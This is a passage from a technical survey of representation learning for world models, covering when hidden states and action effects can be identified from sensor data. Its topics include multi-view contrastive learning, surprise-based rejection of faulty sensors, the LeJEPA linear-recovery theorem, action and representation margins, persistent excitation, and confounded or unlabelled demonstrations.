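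Anything the action doesn't affect cancels too, leaving only the factor it does affect. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that a learner can recover all the independently controllable factors, up to their order and a renaming of each one. The proof requires an invertible sensor, actions whose effects differ enough from the natural changes, and a learned model in which each action affects at most one variable differently from doing nothing. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their training objective encourages this last condition. In four small grid worlds, the method separated the factors better than three alternatives did, and in one of those worlds the separation was perfect.

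*Dueling World Models* (2026) removes distractions by subtracting the average prediction over all actions from the prediction for each action. If a cloud drifts three pixels to the right whatever the robot does, the subtraction removes the cloud. It wouldn't remove the robot's shadow, which changes with the action.

These methods are designed to find what actions control, so they can easily lose the traffic light. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tests this with a feature that the learner needs but can't influence. A model trained to infer actions from its internal states, using data from random actions, scored only 0.52 for retaining the feature. This makes sense, because if a driver brakes at random, the colour of the light doesn't help to explain the braking. It would help if the driver braked only at red lights. Whether a model retains an uncontrolled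 feature can therefore depend on the behaviour policy used to collect its training data.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds four groups, based on control and reward, to an already trained video model. To avoid discarding anything, it requires the groups together to reconstruct the model's original internal state. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average score on ten familiar tasks from 0.175 to 0.199. On six altered versions of familiar tasks, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307, though the score fell on all three with a new maze layout. In four new environments, neither the original nor the modified model did meaningfully better than random actions.

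When Jha and colleagues changed only the background of two scenes, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the internal state fell into the groups that the model doesn't use for the reward, compared with 44% and 46% for corresponding parts of the original internal state. This is good evidence for the division by reward. The evidence for the division by control is much weaker. Only the controllable groups receive the action when the model encodes an image, but the objective doesn't require them to represent the action's effects, and Jha and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

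### What two sensors share

A second sensor provides a clue that doesn't depend on control. Suppose two cameras watch a ball in the rain, and each has a drop of water running down its lens. Let c be the ball's position, and let u₁ and u₂ be the positions of the two drops:

x₁ = g₁(c, u₁), x₂ = g₂(c, u₂)

We train an encoder for each camera so that the two outputs agree whenever the images come from the same moment. If the first encoder's output depended on its camera's drop, moving only that drop would change this output but not the second encoder's. The outputs can therefore agree perfectly only if both depend on the ball alone. *Contrastive learning* trains for this agreement by pulling together the outputs for matching images, and avoids collapse by pushing apart the outputs for images that don't match.

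In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to any number of sensors, each of which may respond to only some of the hidden variables. They call the variables that a group of sensors shares the group's *content*, and the rest *style*. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), contrastive learning can recover the content of any group of sensors as a block, up to a smooth one-to-one transformation.

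The ball example shows what such a result must assume. Each image must determine the positions of both the ball and the drop, so a drop that hides the ball breaks the guarantee. Each drop must also be able to move while everything else stays the same. If wind always pushed both drops the same way, the encoders could agree on the drops' positions too. The learner must also be told which images belong to the same moment, and its outputs must have the right number of dimensions for the shared variables.

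Renaming limits the result further. Agreement between sensors removes what is specific to each one, but it doesn't correct distortion they share. If both cameras have fisheye lenses, the learner may get a single description of the ball's position that is consistent across cameras but still distorted.

A simulator can provide pairs of views where only the distractions differ. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that resemble the target, at nine levels of difficulty, and trains on matching clean and cluttered images. The clean image is in effect the output of a second sensor that detects only the target, and few robots have such a sensor outside a simulation.

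### When every sensor makes the same mistake

Suppose that several thermometers share a power supply, and its voltage affects all their readings. The room's temperature has variance 3, the error from the power supply has variance 1, and each thermometer adds its own independent error with variance 0.5. Each reading has variance 4.5, and the covariance between any two thermometers is 3 + 1 = 4. A learner that attributes all the shared variation to the temperature will estimate the temperature's variance as 4. Adding a hundred more thermometers to the same supply will make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate, because every new covariance is also 4.

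In the multi-view notation, the voltage is a hidden variable that every sensor responds to, so it is part of the content by definition. The theorem correctly recovers the shared block, but not everything in that block lies outside the sensors.

Adding a battery-powered thermometer would help. Its covariance with the others is only 3, so the others share something that it doesn't. But this alone doesn't prove that the extra variance is an error, because a warm draught might reach all the thermometers except the new one.

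A learner can just as easily make the opposite mistake and discard something real because only one sensor detects it. If a microphone picks up the siren of an ambulance that the camera can't see, a learner that keeps only what its sensors share would treat the siren as style, private to the microphone, and discard the ambulance. To decide what is real, the learner needs some information about what each sensor can detect, or it needs to move or replace the sensors one at a time.

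### Rejecting a sensor that has failed

So far, the sensors' properties have stayed the same. When a sensor suddenly fails, a trained world model may be able to detect the failure because the readings no longer match its forecasts. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses this mismatch in a rule for ignoring sensors.

Dreamer keeps a summary h of the past and uses it to forecast the next internal state z. After receiving a reading x, it revises the forecast. The *surprise* measures how much the revision changes it:

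surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Here p is the forecast, q is the revised estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both are bell curves with variance 1, the surprise is half the squared distance between their centres. A shift of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.125, and a shift of 3 gives 4.5.

If the surprise is unusually high, the learner looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the other sensors. Six sensors have 63 combinations, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a faster search, which performed about as well as trying them all. They also switch off sensors at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself raise the surprise.

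They tested this in two simulators, one for driving and one for robots that must avoid hazards. They added glare, jitter, delays and other faults, and did not flag them to the learner. In the driving simulator, up to five sensors failed at once, but at least one always worked. The method kept rewards high as more sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise, it performed about as well as a model trained on such noise.

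A weakness of the rule is that low surprise can also mean that a reading contains no information. In an exact probabilistic model, the average surprise equals the amount of information that the readings provide about the hidden state, so adding a good sensor never lowers it. A camera that always showed what the model expected would cause no surprise, even if it were replaying an old recording. Zollicoffer and colleagues start the search only when surprise is abnormal, and they let the designer list sensors that the learner must keep, but neither measure would detect the recording.

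With only one sensor, the learner can't compare combinations of sensors, so it checks how well the model reconstructs the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the learner rejects the image, tries to clean it and checks again. If the cleaned image also fails, the learner ignores it and relies on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. These predictions gradually drift from the real state, so the learner has to realign its memory afterwards.

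Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied this to Cosmos, a video-generation model, after corrupting its input with a probability or proportion of 75% for each type of fault. An overall quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810. The score rose from 0.719 to 0.812 for jitter and from 0.787 to 0.810 for partly covered images. It measures qualities such as consistency and smoothness, so it doesn't show that the predicted events were correct.

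### A broken sensor or a surprising event?

Suppose a car's world model predicts a green light and gives red a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the camera clearly shows red. The surprise is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, compared with about 0.001 for green. The car's laser and radar sensors can't detect colour, so their readings don't contradict the prediction. If the surprise is high enough to start the search over combinations of sensors, the combination with the lowest surprise leaves out the camera, and the car continues as if the light were green.

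Comparing the two explanations gives a different answer. Suppose the camera develops a fault in 1 out of 100,000 moments, and 1 in 1,000 faults would make a green light look red. Such a fault has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so a real red light is about 100,000 times more likely. Surprise measures only how badly a reading fits the forecast, so it can't show which explanation is more likely. The learner also needs a model of how its sensors fail, with the condition of each sensor included in the hidden state.

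The test for a single sensor makes a different mistake. It reconstructs each image without using the summary of the past, so it checks whether the image resembles the training data, not whether it follows from the previous image. It will probably accept an image of a pedestrian stepping out unexpectedly if the training data included pedestrians, but it may reject an image of an elephant on the road as a fault if the training data included no elephants.

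Zollicoffer and colleagues tested only artificial corruption, not rare real events, so their results don't show how often the method would make either mistake. They also cite earlier work, with the same first author, that uses a world model's surprise to detect new situations. Surprise can therefore indicate either a change in the world or a sensor failure.

Other sensors can sometimes show whether an unexpected reading comes from a real event or a sensor fault. A child running into the road should affect the camera, laser and radar together, in ways that fit a single moving object, while a loose camera cable affects only the camera. Later readings can also help. They usually become predictable again after a real event, since the child continues along a path, whereas a loose cable may keep producing nonsense. But a frozen camera's readings are perfectly predictable too, and a car approaching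 a child may have to brake before it has collected enough readings to distinguish a real event from a fault.

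## Recovering hidden states by watching how they change

Later readings can help show whether a surprising image came from a real event or a faulty camera. They can also resolve the earlier example, where single readings left unclear whether a variance of 4 came from a Gaussian signal of variance 3 with noise of variance 1, or from a signal and noise of variance 2 each.

Suppose the signal has variance 3 and changes gradually, and the readings arrive in order. At each step, the new signal is 0.9 times the old one plus an independent random change. We call 0.9 the signal's *persistence*. The sensor noise is memoryless, meaning the error in each reading is independent of the errors in the others. Readings one step apart therefore share only the signal, and their covariance is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. For readings two steps apart, it is 0.9² × 3 = 2.43.

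A learner that knows none of these numbers can measure the variance and the two covariances, then work backwards:

- persistence = 2.43 / 2.7 = 0.9
- signal variance = 2.7 / 0.9 = 3
- noise variance = 4 − 3 = 1

A signal with variance 2 would need a persistence of 1.35 to produce a covariance of 2.7, and it would then grow without limit. The method needs some persistence, because a memoryless signal would make both covariances zero.

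### When the sensor's errors persist

Many sensor errors last longer than one reading. Suppose a thermometer's error has variance 1 and also has persistence 0.9. The covariances are now 3.6 and 3.24, so the same calculation gives a signal variance of 4 and no noise, which means the learner has counted the thermometer's error as part of the room's temperature.

If the error has persistence 0.5, the covariances at the first three lags are 3.2, 2.68 and about 2.31. A single persistent signal that fits the first two would give about 2.24 at the third, so the learner can tell that one such signal isn't enough to explain the data. With enough lags, it can recover two components, with variances 3 and 1 and persistences 0.9 and 0.5. But it can't tell from the covariances which component is the room and which is the thermometer's error, because a slowly changing room with a short-lived thermometer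 error produces the same covariances as a quickly changing room with a slowly drifting thermometer.

### Adding time to nonlinear component analysis

A sensor that warps its readings is harder to deal with than one that adds noise, but the order of the readings can help here too.

In 2014, Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott gave what Hyvärinen and colleagues say is probably the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing. They built on *slow feature analysis*, which looks for functions of the readings that change as slowly as possible. Their proof requires every source to change at a different speed, which Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases.

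Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used a different kind of change. Suppose several people are talking, and each voice gets louder and quieter over time. We cut the recording into segments and train a network to recognize which segment a reading came from. To do this well, the network has to extract features of the individual voices, because those vary between segments. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the network recovers a linear mixture of the sources, with each source separately distorted. Ordinary ICA can then undo the mixing, but the distortion remains and can lose information. For example, the network may recover a source's absolute value but not its sign.

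A year later, they covered sources whose behaviour stays the same over time but whose successive values depend on each other. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) reports that this method works even for sources with identical distributions if each source's dependence on the past is "non-Gaussian enough". Gaussian sources still need the conditions from 2014. The same paper generalizes these methods to use any suitable side information, such as the time of a reading or the reading before it.

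*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) connected this work to variational autoencoders, which learn an encoder together with a decoder that turns internal states back into readings. A JEPA has no decoder, so until 2026 it was unclear whether similar guarantees could apply to it.

### The states that change least

Klindt and colleagues prove such a guarantee for LeJEPA. They consider worlds that meet three assumptions:

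- The coordinates of the hidden state are independent, and each changes independently of the others.
- The distribution of hidden states stays the same over time.
- The next value of each coordinate is a function of its present value plus noise that doesn't depend on that value.

The main theorem adds that the hidden states form a round Gaussian cloud and that every coordinate follows the law

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

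where η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 and ρ is the persistence, between 0 and 1. The square root keeps the variance of z′ at 1. With ρ = 0.9, for instance, 0.81 comes from the old value and 0.19 from the noise.

The learner receives pairs of successive readings, g(z) and g(z′), and trains an encoder f. Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the internal state that results from the hidden state z. LeJEPA minimizes

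average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

while keeping the distribution of h(z) a round Gaussian cloud, which prevents collapse. The version in the theorem has no predictor.

If the unknown sensor g is invertible, a flexible enough encoder f can undo it and then apply any function h to the hidden state. Choosing f therefore amounts to choosing h, so we can ignore g and ask which functions of the true state change least from one step to the next.

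Each output of h has variance 1, so its average squared change is 2 minus twice the correlation between its successive values. The best output is the one with the highest correlation. Suppose ρ = 0.9. A linear feature, such as z itself, has a correlation of 0.9. For the quadratic feature z² − 1, the average next value given the present state is

0.81z² + 0.19 − 1 = 0.81(z² − 1)

so its correlation is only 0.81. The corresponding cubic feature, z³ − 3z, has a correlation of 0.9³ = 0.729. These features belong to a family called the *Hermite polynomials*, and the polynomial of degree d has correlation ρᵈ.

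Any feature with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials. Polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated with each other, both at the same moment and from one step to the next. The correlation of a mixture is therefore the average of the separate correlations, weighted by each degree's share of the variance. If a feature gets 80% of its variance from a linear part and 20% from a quadratic part, its correlation is

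0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882

Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so every output of the best encoder must be linear. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The internal states then follow the same law as the hidden states, so the learner also recovers the dynamics.

Comparing successive readings can rule out a wrong encoder even when its outputs have the right distribution. One of Klindt and colleagues' test sensors, for example, turns each point of a two-dimensional cloud around the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. This leaves a Gaussian cloud Gaussian, so an encoder that passes the readings on unchanged already meets the Gaussian requirement. But if the state moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), the sensor turns these points by 180 and 270 degrees, to (−1, 0) and (0, −1.5),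 so a step of 0.5 in the world becomes a jump of about 1.8 in the readings.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that a nearly optimal encoder is nearly linear. If its loss exceeds the linear optimum by δ, at most δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) of the outputs' total variance can be nonlinear. For one output with the 80–20 mixture and ρ = 0.9, the loss is 0.236 instead of 0.2, so the bound is 0.036/0.18, or 20%, which is exactly the quadratic share. Using the bound requires knowing ρ, because a correlation of 0.882 could come from this mixture or from a linear feature in a world with ρ = 0.882. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but took some standard results as given.

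### The rotation that remains

The theorem leaves the rotation Q undetermined. A rotated cloud looks the same and follows the same law, so watching how the states change doesn't reveal the original axes either.

Zheng and colleagues instead use information about which sensor readings each hidden variable affects. Suppose a cup's position affects two pixels and a knife's position affects two others, which makes four links between hidden variables and readings. If the model uses the sum and difference of the two positions, each variable affects all four pixels, which makes eight links. Their method, DSReg, takes a representation that is correct up to a rotation and looks for the rotation with the fewest links. They prove that this recovers each hidden variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of readings and their effects don't happen to cancel. The first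 condition can fail for variables that belong to the sensor. For example, a camera's tilt and exposure may both affect every pixel, so this method couldn't separate them.

Differences in how quickly coordinates change can also help separate them. If one coordinate has persistence 0.95 and another 0.9, an equal mixture has persistence 0.925, so the slowest feature is the first coordinate alone. This is why individual sources could be separated in the 2014 proof.

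But when speeds differ too much, learning all the outputs at once can fail. Suppose a ball's position has persistence 0.9 and the amount of dirt on the lens has persistence 0.99. The dirt's linear feature then has a correlation over time of 0.99 and its quadratic feature about 0.98, both higher than the ball's 0.9. If the encoder has two outputs that only need to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, both will encode the dirt, and the ball's position will be lost. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution when they gave the coordinates different persistences. To avoid it, the lowest persistence must be greater than the square of the highest.

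The example also shows that the theorem doesn't separate the environment from the sensor. The dirt changes the image, so it is part of the hidden state z, and the training objective favours it because it changes slowly.

### Why the states have to be Gaussian

Gaussian sources are the ones that linear ICA can't separate. But Klindt and colleagues prove that in their class of worlds, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best representation is always linear.

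If training forces the internal states to be exactly Gaussian, this is almost immediate, because a rotation can't turn a non-Gaussian cloud into a Gaussian one. Their proof covers a weaker requirement, that the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It treats the state as moving in very small steps with constant noise. For the distribution p to stay the same, the average movement at z must be proportional to the slope of log p(z), so the state tends to return to where it is most often found. A linear feature can be the slowest one only if this pull is proportional to the distance from the centre. The slope of log p(z) must then equal −cz for some constant c, which gives

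log p(z) = −cz²/2 + constant

This is the bell curve.

For other distributions, the slowest feature still increases with the state, but not linearly. Suppose a cart wanders at random along a rail between walls at −1 and 1, spending equal time everywhere. The slowest feature of its position z is sin(πz/2), which is nearly flat close to the walls. A learner that extracts slow features would therefore compress the ends of the rail even if its camera had no distortion.

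The linear law is a separate assumption, because Gaussian states and the other three assumptions don't imply it. Klindt and colleagues claimed that they did in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, but the current version gives a counterexample. Suppose each step first reverses the sign of any state between −1 and 1, then applies the usual law with ρ = 0.9. The states remain Gaussian, but the correlation of z between consecutive steps falls to about 0.54, while that of z² − 1 is still 0.81. The linear law does follow if the state changes continuously in time with constant noise.

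The Gaussian is also not special outside this class of worlds. A viewing direction, for example, is a point on a sphere, and adding independent noise to its coordinates would push it off the surface. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) study states that move along such surfaces. They prove that if the states are spread evenly over a sphere, and training pushes the internal states towards the same even distribution, the best encoder recovers the true states up to a rotation or reflection. This requires the designer to know the shape of the space in advance. In their experiments, targets with the wrong shape distorted the representation.

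A different training objective can also remove the need for Gaussian states. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) considers models that fit the whole distribution of the next internal state given the present one, and assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian. Under this assumption, the best representation recovers the hidden states up to a linear map and a shift, whatever their overall distribution. For example, if the errors have the same spread everywhere, stretching one part of an axis would make the errors there larger, so the model would no longer fit.

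### From simulated sensors to a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial worlds with between 2 and 4,096 hidden dimensions, using a random nonlinear network to simulate the sensor. A linear formula predicted the hidden states from the raw readings with an R² of only about 0.72 to 0.78. When it predicted them from the trained representation instead, R² stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions R² fell to 0.66, because training used batches of 256 examples, too few to estimate the spread in so many directions. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 brought R² back above 0.999.

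These results show that training can find the solution the theorem describes, but the encoder's task was unusually easy. Its architecture matched the inverse of the simulated sensor, so it only had to learn the right parameter values. Klindt and colleagues chose this design so that any failure would come from training and not from a limited encoder. With an ordinary network and eight hidden dimensions, R² was still about 0.99.

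They also tried a more realistic sensor, a simulated camera that takes 64 by 64 pixel images of an arm with two joints. The hidden state is therefore a pair of angles. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian law with a persistence between 0.9 and 0.99, R² was about 0.95. With a persistence of 0.3, it was only 0.67.

They then used angles from 10,000 recordings of an arm that a trained controller was moving towards targets, and compared images between 1 and 64 frames apart. A linear function of the two angles now explained at most half the variance of the representation, and it explained the most at 8 frames. But at that spacing, a linear formula could still predict the shoulder angle from the representation with an R² of 0.80 and the wrist angle with an R² of 0.78, so the representation contained much of the information about the arm in a distorted form.

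This drop fits the claim that non-Gaussian states prevent linear recovery, but several assumptions failed at once. The controller kept the wrist near two preferred positions, and the two joints had different persistences. The shoulder could also turn all the way round, and in 13.6% of the recorded states its angle was beyond 180 degrees in either direction. An arm at 190 degrees looks the same as one at −170, so the image didn't determine the angle as the experiment defined it. The test images showed random Gaussian poses in both conditions, so some of the drop may also have come from poses that were rare in the controller's recordings.

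Nicollier and colleagues avoid the problem with full turns by treating each joint angle as a point on a circle, which makes the state of a two-jointed arm a point on a torus. Their theory assumes that the arm visits all poses equally often, so it wouldn't cover the controller, which moves the wrist to certain positions more often than others.

Klindt and colleagues got clearer evidence about the hidden distribution from a separate experiment, in which they varied its shape from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. Linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian. Heavy tails harmed recovery less with LeJEPA, which requires Gaussian outputs, than with a method that only makes the outputs uncorrelated with equal variance. The team suggests collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions.

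### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee requires a reversible sensor, an assumption Nicollier and colleagues state explicitly. A single image of a moving cart violates this assumption if the hidden state includes velocity. Even with two successive images as input, the cart would violate the assumption that each coordinate changes independently, because its next position depends on its velocity. Sensor noise also breaks the guarantee, because no encoder can undo it exactly. The covariance calculation can separate memoryless noise from a persistent signal when the sensor adds them together, whereas the LeJEPA theorem handles an unknown warp without noise.

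The theorem also assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as the hidden state. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that LeWorldModel uses 192 dimensions, far more than the worlds it models need, and that the guarantee is unproven in this case. In Klindt and colleagues' experiments, extra dimensions did little harm with one sensor. With the sensor that turns points around the centre, the encoder filled the extra dimensions with nonlinear functions of the state. The true state was still easy to read out, but distances between internal states no longer had to match distances in the world.

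Adding a predictor creates another gap, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted encoder. This didn't happen in Klindt and colleagues' tests, where R² was about 0.99 whether they used no predictor, a linear one or a small neural network. However, they have no proof that it can't happen.

Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone can't show whether the hidden states are Gaussian. They consider the assumption reasonable for two reasons, which they describe as arguments rather than evidence. A Gaussian adds the least structure for a given mean and covariance, and many important quantities are sums of small effects, which tend to be Gaussian.

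A learner can still check part of the assumption by testing whether its internal states follow the linear law. If they don't, either training has failed or the world isn't of the assumed kind. But passing the test doesn't prove that the true states are Gaussian. Suppose the true state is w = z³, where z is Gaussian and follows the linear law. This world produces the same readings as one whose state is z, because w is just a relabelling of z. The theorem excludes this world because the noise in w is larger when w is far from zero, but the learner can't observe that noise without knowing whether the true state is w or z.

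## What actions reveal that watching does not

The LeJEPA theorem applies to a learner that only watches, which can recover at best the average change under the behaviour policy. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to learners that are given the actions that produced their data, with one condition for recovering the hidden state and another for recovering how that state responds to actions.

### When the state is recoverable

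In their world, the next state is

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ

where A and B are fixed matrices and ξ is Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the state or the action. The states form a round Gaussian cloud at every step. The actions are Gaussian too, and may depend on the state. The sensor g is unknown and nonlinear, but invertible. The learner trains an encoder h together with a predictor F that receives the action, and minimizes

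average of ‖h(x′) − F(h(x), a)‖²

while keeping its internal states in a round Gaussian cloud.

Each coordinate of the next state has variance 1. Part of this variance comes from the present state and action, which the learner can use for prediction, and the rest is noise. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of Az + Ba give the predictable shares along its principal directions. Zhang and colleagues define the *representation margin* as

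(smallest eigenvalue) − (largest eigenvalue)²

and require it to be positive.

As in the passive case, the condition keeps nonlinear features from competing with the true coordinates. If the most predictable coordinate, z₁, has a share of 0.9, the feature z₁² has a share of 0.9² = 0.81. If the other coordinate has a share of 0.85, the margin is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, and the best encoder recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. If the other coordinate's share is only 0.7, the margin is −0.11 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

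Without actions, the shares are the squares of the persistences, and the condition is the same as the passive one. Actions can change the shares. For example, a pointer might jump at every step to a position set by a random command. Its successive positions are unrelated, so a learner that only compares successive images gains nothing by representing it. But if the learner also knows the commands, the pointer may be the most predictable part of the image.

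Actions can also make the condition harder to meet. If a robot's arm follows its commands with a share of 0.99, everything else in the state needs a share above 0.98.

A small margin also makes the result fragile. With a margin of 0.04, an encoder whose loss is 0.01 above the optimum could have a nonlinear part with variance up to 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, out of a total variance of 2 across the two coordinates.

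### How a habit hides the effect of an action

The theorem's other condition concerns the *action margin*, the variance that remains in the actions once the state is fixed, measured in the direction where it is smallest. If both margins are positive, every optimal model also has the right response to every action, including actions that were rare in the data, in the same rotated coordinates as the states.

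Consider again a heater whose setting depends on the room's temperature. Let z be the temperature relative to its target and a the heater's setting relative to its average, both in units that give them variance 1. Suppose the true law is

z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a + noise

and the owner always sets a = −z. The action margin is then zero and, as before, the records show only the combined effect of the room and the owner's habit, here 0.4z. In matrix form, if a = Kz, the data determine A + BK but not A and B separately.

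Now suppose the owner experiments a little:

a = −√(1 − σ²) z + σ × (fresh random number)

The action margin is σ². With σ = 0.1, the habitual setting is about −0.995z and the margin is 0.01, so the theorem applies. But consider a model that predicts

z′ = −0.095z − 0.5a

In this model, turning up the heater cools the room. Its prediction differs from the correct one by 0.995z + a, which is the experimental part of the owner's setting. On the recorded data, this difference adds an average squared error of 0.01. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.84 because of the noise, so the training loss rises only from about 0.84 to 0.85. If the settings varied around the habit with variance 1, the same mistake would add an error of 1.

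Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that, for any excess error δ under the behaviour policy, some model has error δ/σ² on the more varied actions. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this model, or that no model could be worse. More data would help, but the amount needed also grows as 1/σ². If the learner could see z directly, ordinary regression would need about 8,400 steps to estimate the heater's effect with a standard error of 0.1. With the same noise and σ = 1, it would need about 84.

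### Four sensors and a planner

Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions with two-dimensional states and four simulated sensors. One twists the plane into a spiral, one bends it into a parabola, and two distort it with sine waves. They used 100,000 transitions and five training runs for each setting.

In the first experiment, the larger eigenvalue stayed at 0.6 while the smaller one rose from 0.1 to 0.6, making the representation margin positive once the smaller eigenvalue passed 0.36. Errors in both the states and their responses to actions fell steadily for all four sensors, with no sudden change at 0.36. This suggests a positive margin is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses this condition to rule out features such as z₁², but an encoder can't output z₁² itself because the values of z₁² don't follow a bell curve.

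The experiments then varied σ from 0 to 1. With σ = 0, the models recovered the states well and predicted the results of habitual actions accurately, but made large errors on a broad range of other actions. More exploration reduced these errors.

The errors also affected planning. A planner considered 210 plans, each repeating one action for six steps, and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. Each of the 180 goals was the exact endpoint of at least one plan. The chosen plans often ended far from the goal when the training data included little exploration, but nearly always reached it when the data included ample exploration.

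These worlds satisfied the theorem's main structural assumptions, including linear dynamics and a sensor that loses no information. The theorem also covers only the average next state, which is not enough for a planner that must account for how uncertain an outcome is.

Recordings of real robots often have the same gap. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that a world model must be reliable for many bad actions, which are scarce in robot data. Their method looks for useful actions to try. A generator trained on videos proposes a plausible future, a second network infers an action that might lead there, and the world model predicts that action's result. The robot then tries the action with the largest mismatch between the proposed and predicted futures. On nine simulated tasks, the method doubled the world model's sample efficiency and improved the resulting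 policies by over 22%.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers have long known that they can learn a machine's full response only if its inputs vary enough. They call such inputs *persistently exciting*. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order K if no fixed set of weights, other than all zeros, gives a weighted sum of zero for every stretch of K successive inputs. To check this, engineers write each stretch as a column of a matrix and test whether the rows are linearly independent.

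A constant input of 1 has order 1, because each input minus the next is zero. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 also has order 1, because any two successive inputs sum to zero. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has order 3.

In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved a result now called the *fundamental lemma*. If an experiment on a controllable, noise-free linear system with n state variables uses an input that is persistently exciting of order n + L, then every L-step record of inputs and outputs the system could produce is a weighted sum of L-step stretches from that experiment. Engineers can predict the response to a new input by finding a weighted sum that matches the recent past and the new input, then reading off the outputs. As *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) explains, the data can therefore take the place of a model with explicit parameters.

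The cart on its rail has two state variables, position and velocity, so n is 2. Covering every possible four-step record requires an input of order 6, which takes at least 11 pushes.

*A note on input signal generators* (2026) describes what happens with less variation in a system with one input and one output. Below order L, the data are never sufficient. From order L to just below n + L, they are typically insufficient for some starting states. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that some systems need an order lower than n + L. For example, ten identical rooms with separate heaters have ten state variables, but order 1 + L is enough because each room cools in the same way.

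*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) notes that the lemma is exact only without noise. Noise also makes it risky to judge inputs by their variety alone. In a draughty room, a thermostat that sets a = −z produces irregular settings that can pass the test for a high order. But the settings depend entirely on the temperature, so the records can't separate the heater's effect from the room's own behaviour. The action margin avoids this mistake by counting only variation that the state doesn't explain.

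### When the person in the recording knew more

Variation in the actions that the recorded state doesn't explain can be misleading too. Suppose the owner turns up the heater by exactly w whenever an open window lets in a draught of strength w, and the records include temperatures and heater settings but not the draught. If the true law is z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a − w and a = w, then the data follow z′ = 0.9z − 0.5a. The settings vary freely at every temperature, yet even from unlimited records a learner will conclude that heating cools the room. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the noise is independent of the action.

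Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, distinguishes what usually follows an action in the records from what would follow if the learner chose that action. The two agree if every action has some chance of occurring in each recorded situation, nothing outside the record influenced both the choice and the outcome, and an action has the same effect whether it was recorded or chosen by the learner. The owner's records violate the second condition. Setting the heater at random for a while would reveal its true effect.

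Yu also constructs a family of environments with two actions in which every learner that only observes must do badly in at least one environment, while one informative experiment makes perfect choices possible. An example with two doors shows how this might happen. In every recording, people take the left door and receive half a point. The right door gives one point in some buildings and nothing in others. A learner that only watches the recordings can't tell the buildings apart, so it must choose the right door with the same probability p in all of them. Compared with the best choice, it loses (1 − p)/2 points on average in the first kind of building and p/2 in the second, so for any p it loses at least a quarter of a point in one of them. Opening the right door once would show the learner which kind of building it is in, and it could then always choose the better door.

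Some recent robot models first predict a future and then infer an action that leads to it. Yu proves that if such a model learns perfectly from recorded behaviour, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as a model that copies that behaviour directly. Predicting the future first may make training easier, but it doesn't compare the results of different actions.

Recorded actions don't show which parts of the state influenced them. *CausalWAM* proves that a model can fit all the observations and actions while letting its actions depend on parts of the state that had no influence on the original choice. For example, a model could make a car's braking depend on the colour of the car ahead as well as its distance. The paper proposes favouring models in which as few state variables as possible influence the action.

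### Videos without action labels

Most videos don't record the actions. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that changes channels. A video of the screen can't show whether somebody is using a remote control or the television is broken.

Schur proves that this ambiguity is general when all the data come from one behaviour policy. Suppose the next channel is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The viewer might be pressing two buttons equally often, each of which always selects its own channel. Or each button might select its own channel only three times out of four. The videos would look the same in both cases, but a viewer who wanted channel 1 could always get it in the first and would fail a quarter of the time in the second. Renaming the buttons doesn't turn one case into the other.

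The remedy is to use several demonstrators and record who is acting. If the channel changes equally often for everybody, the television is probably responsible. If it changes more often for some people, and their identity can affect the screen only through what they press, they must be acting differently. For demonstrator e and reading x,

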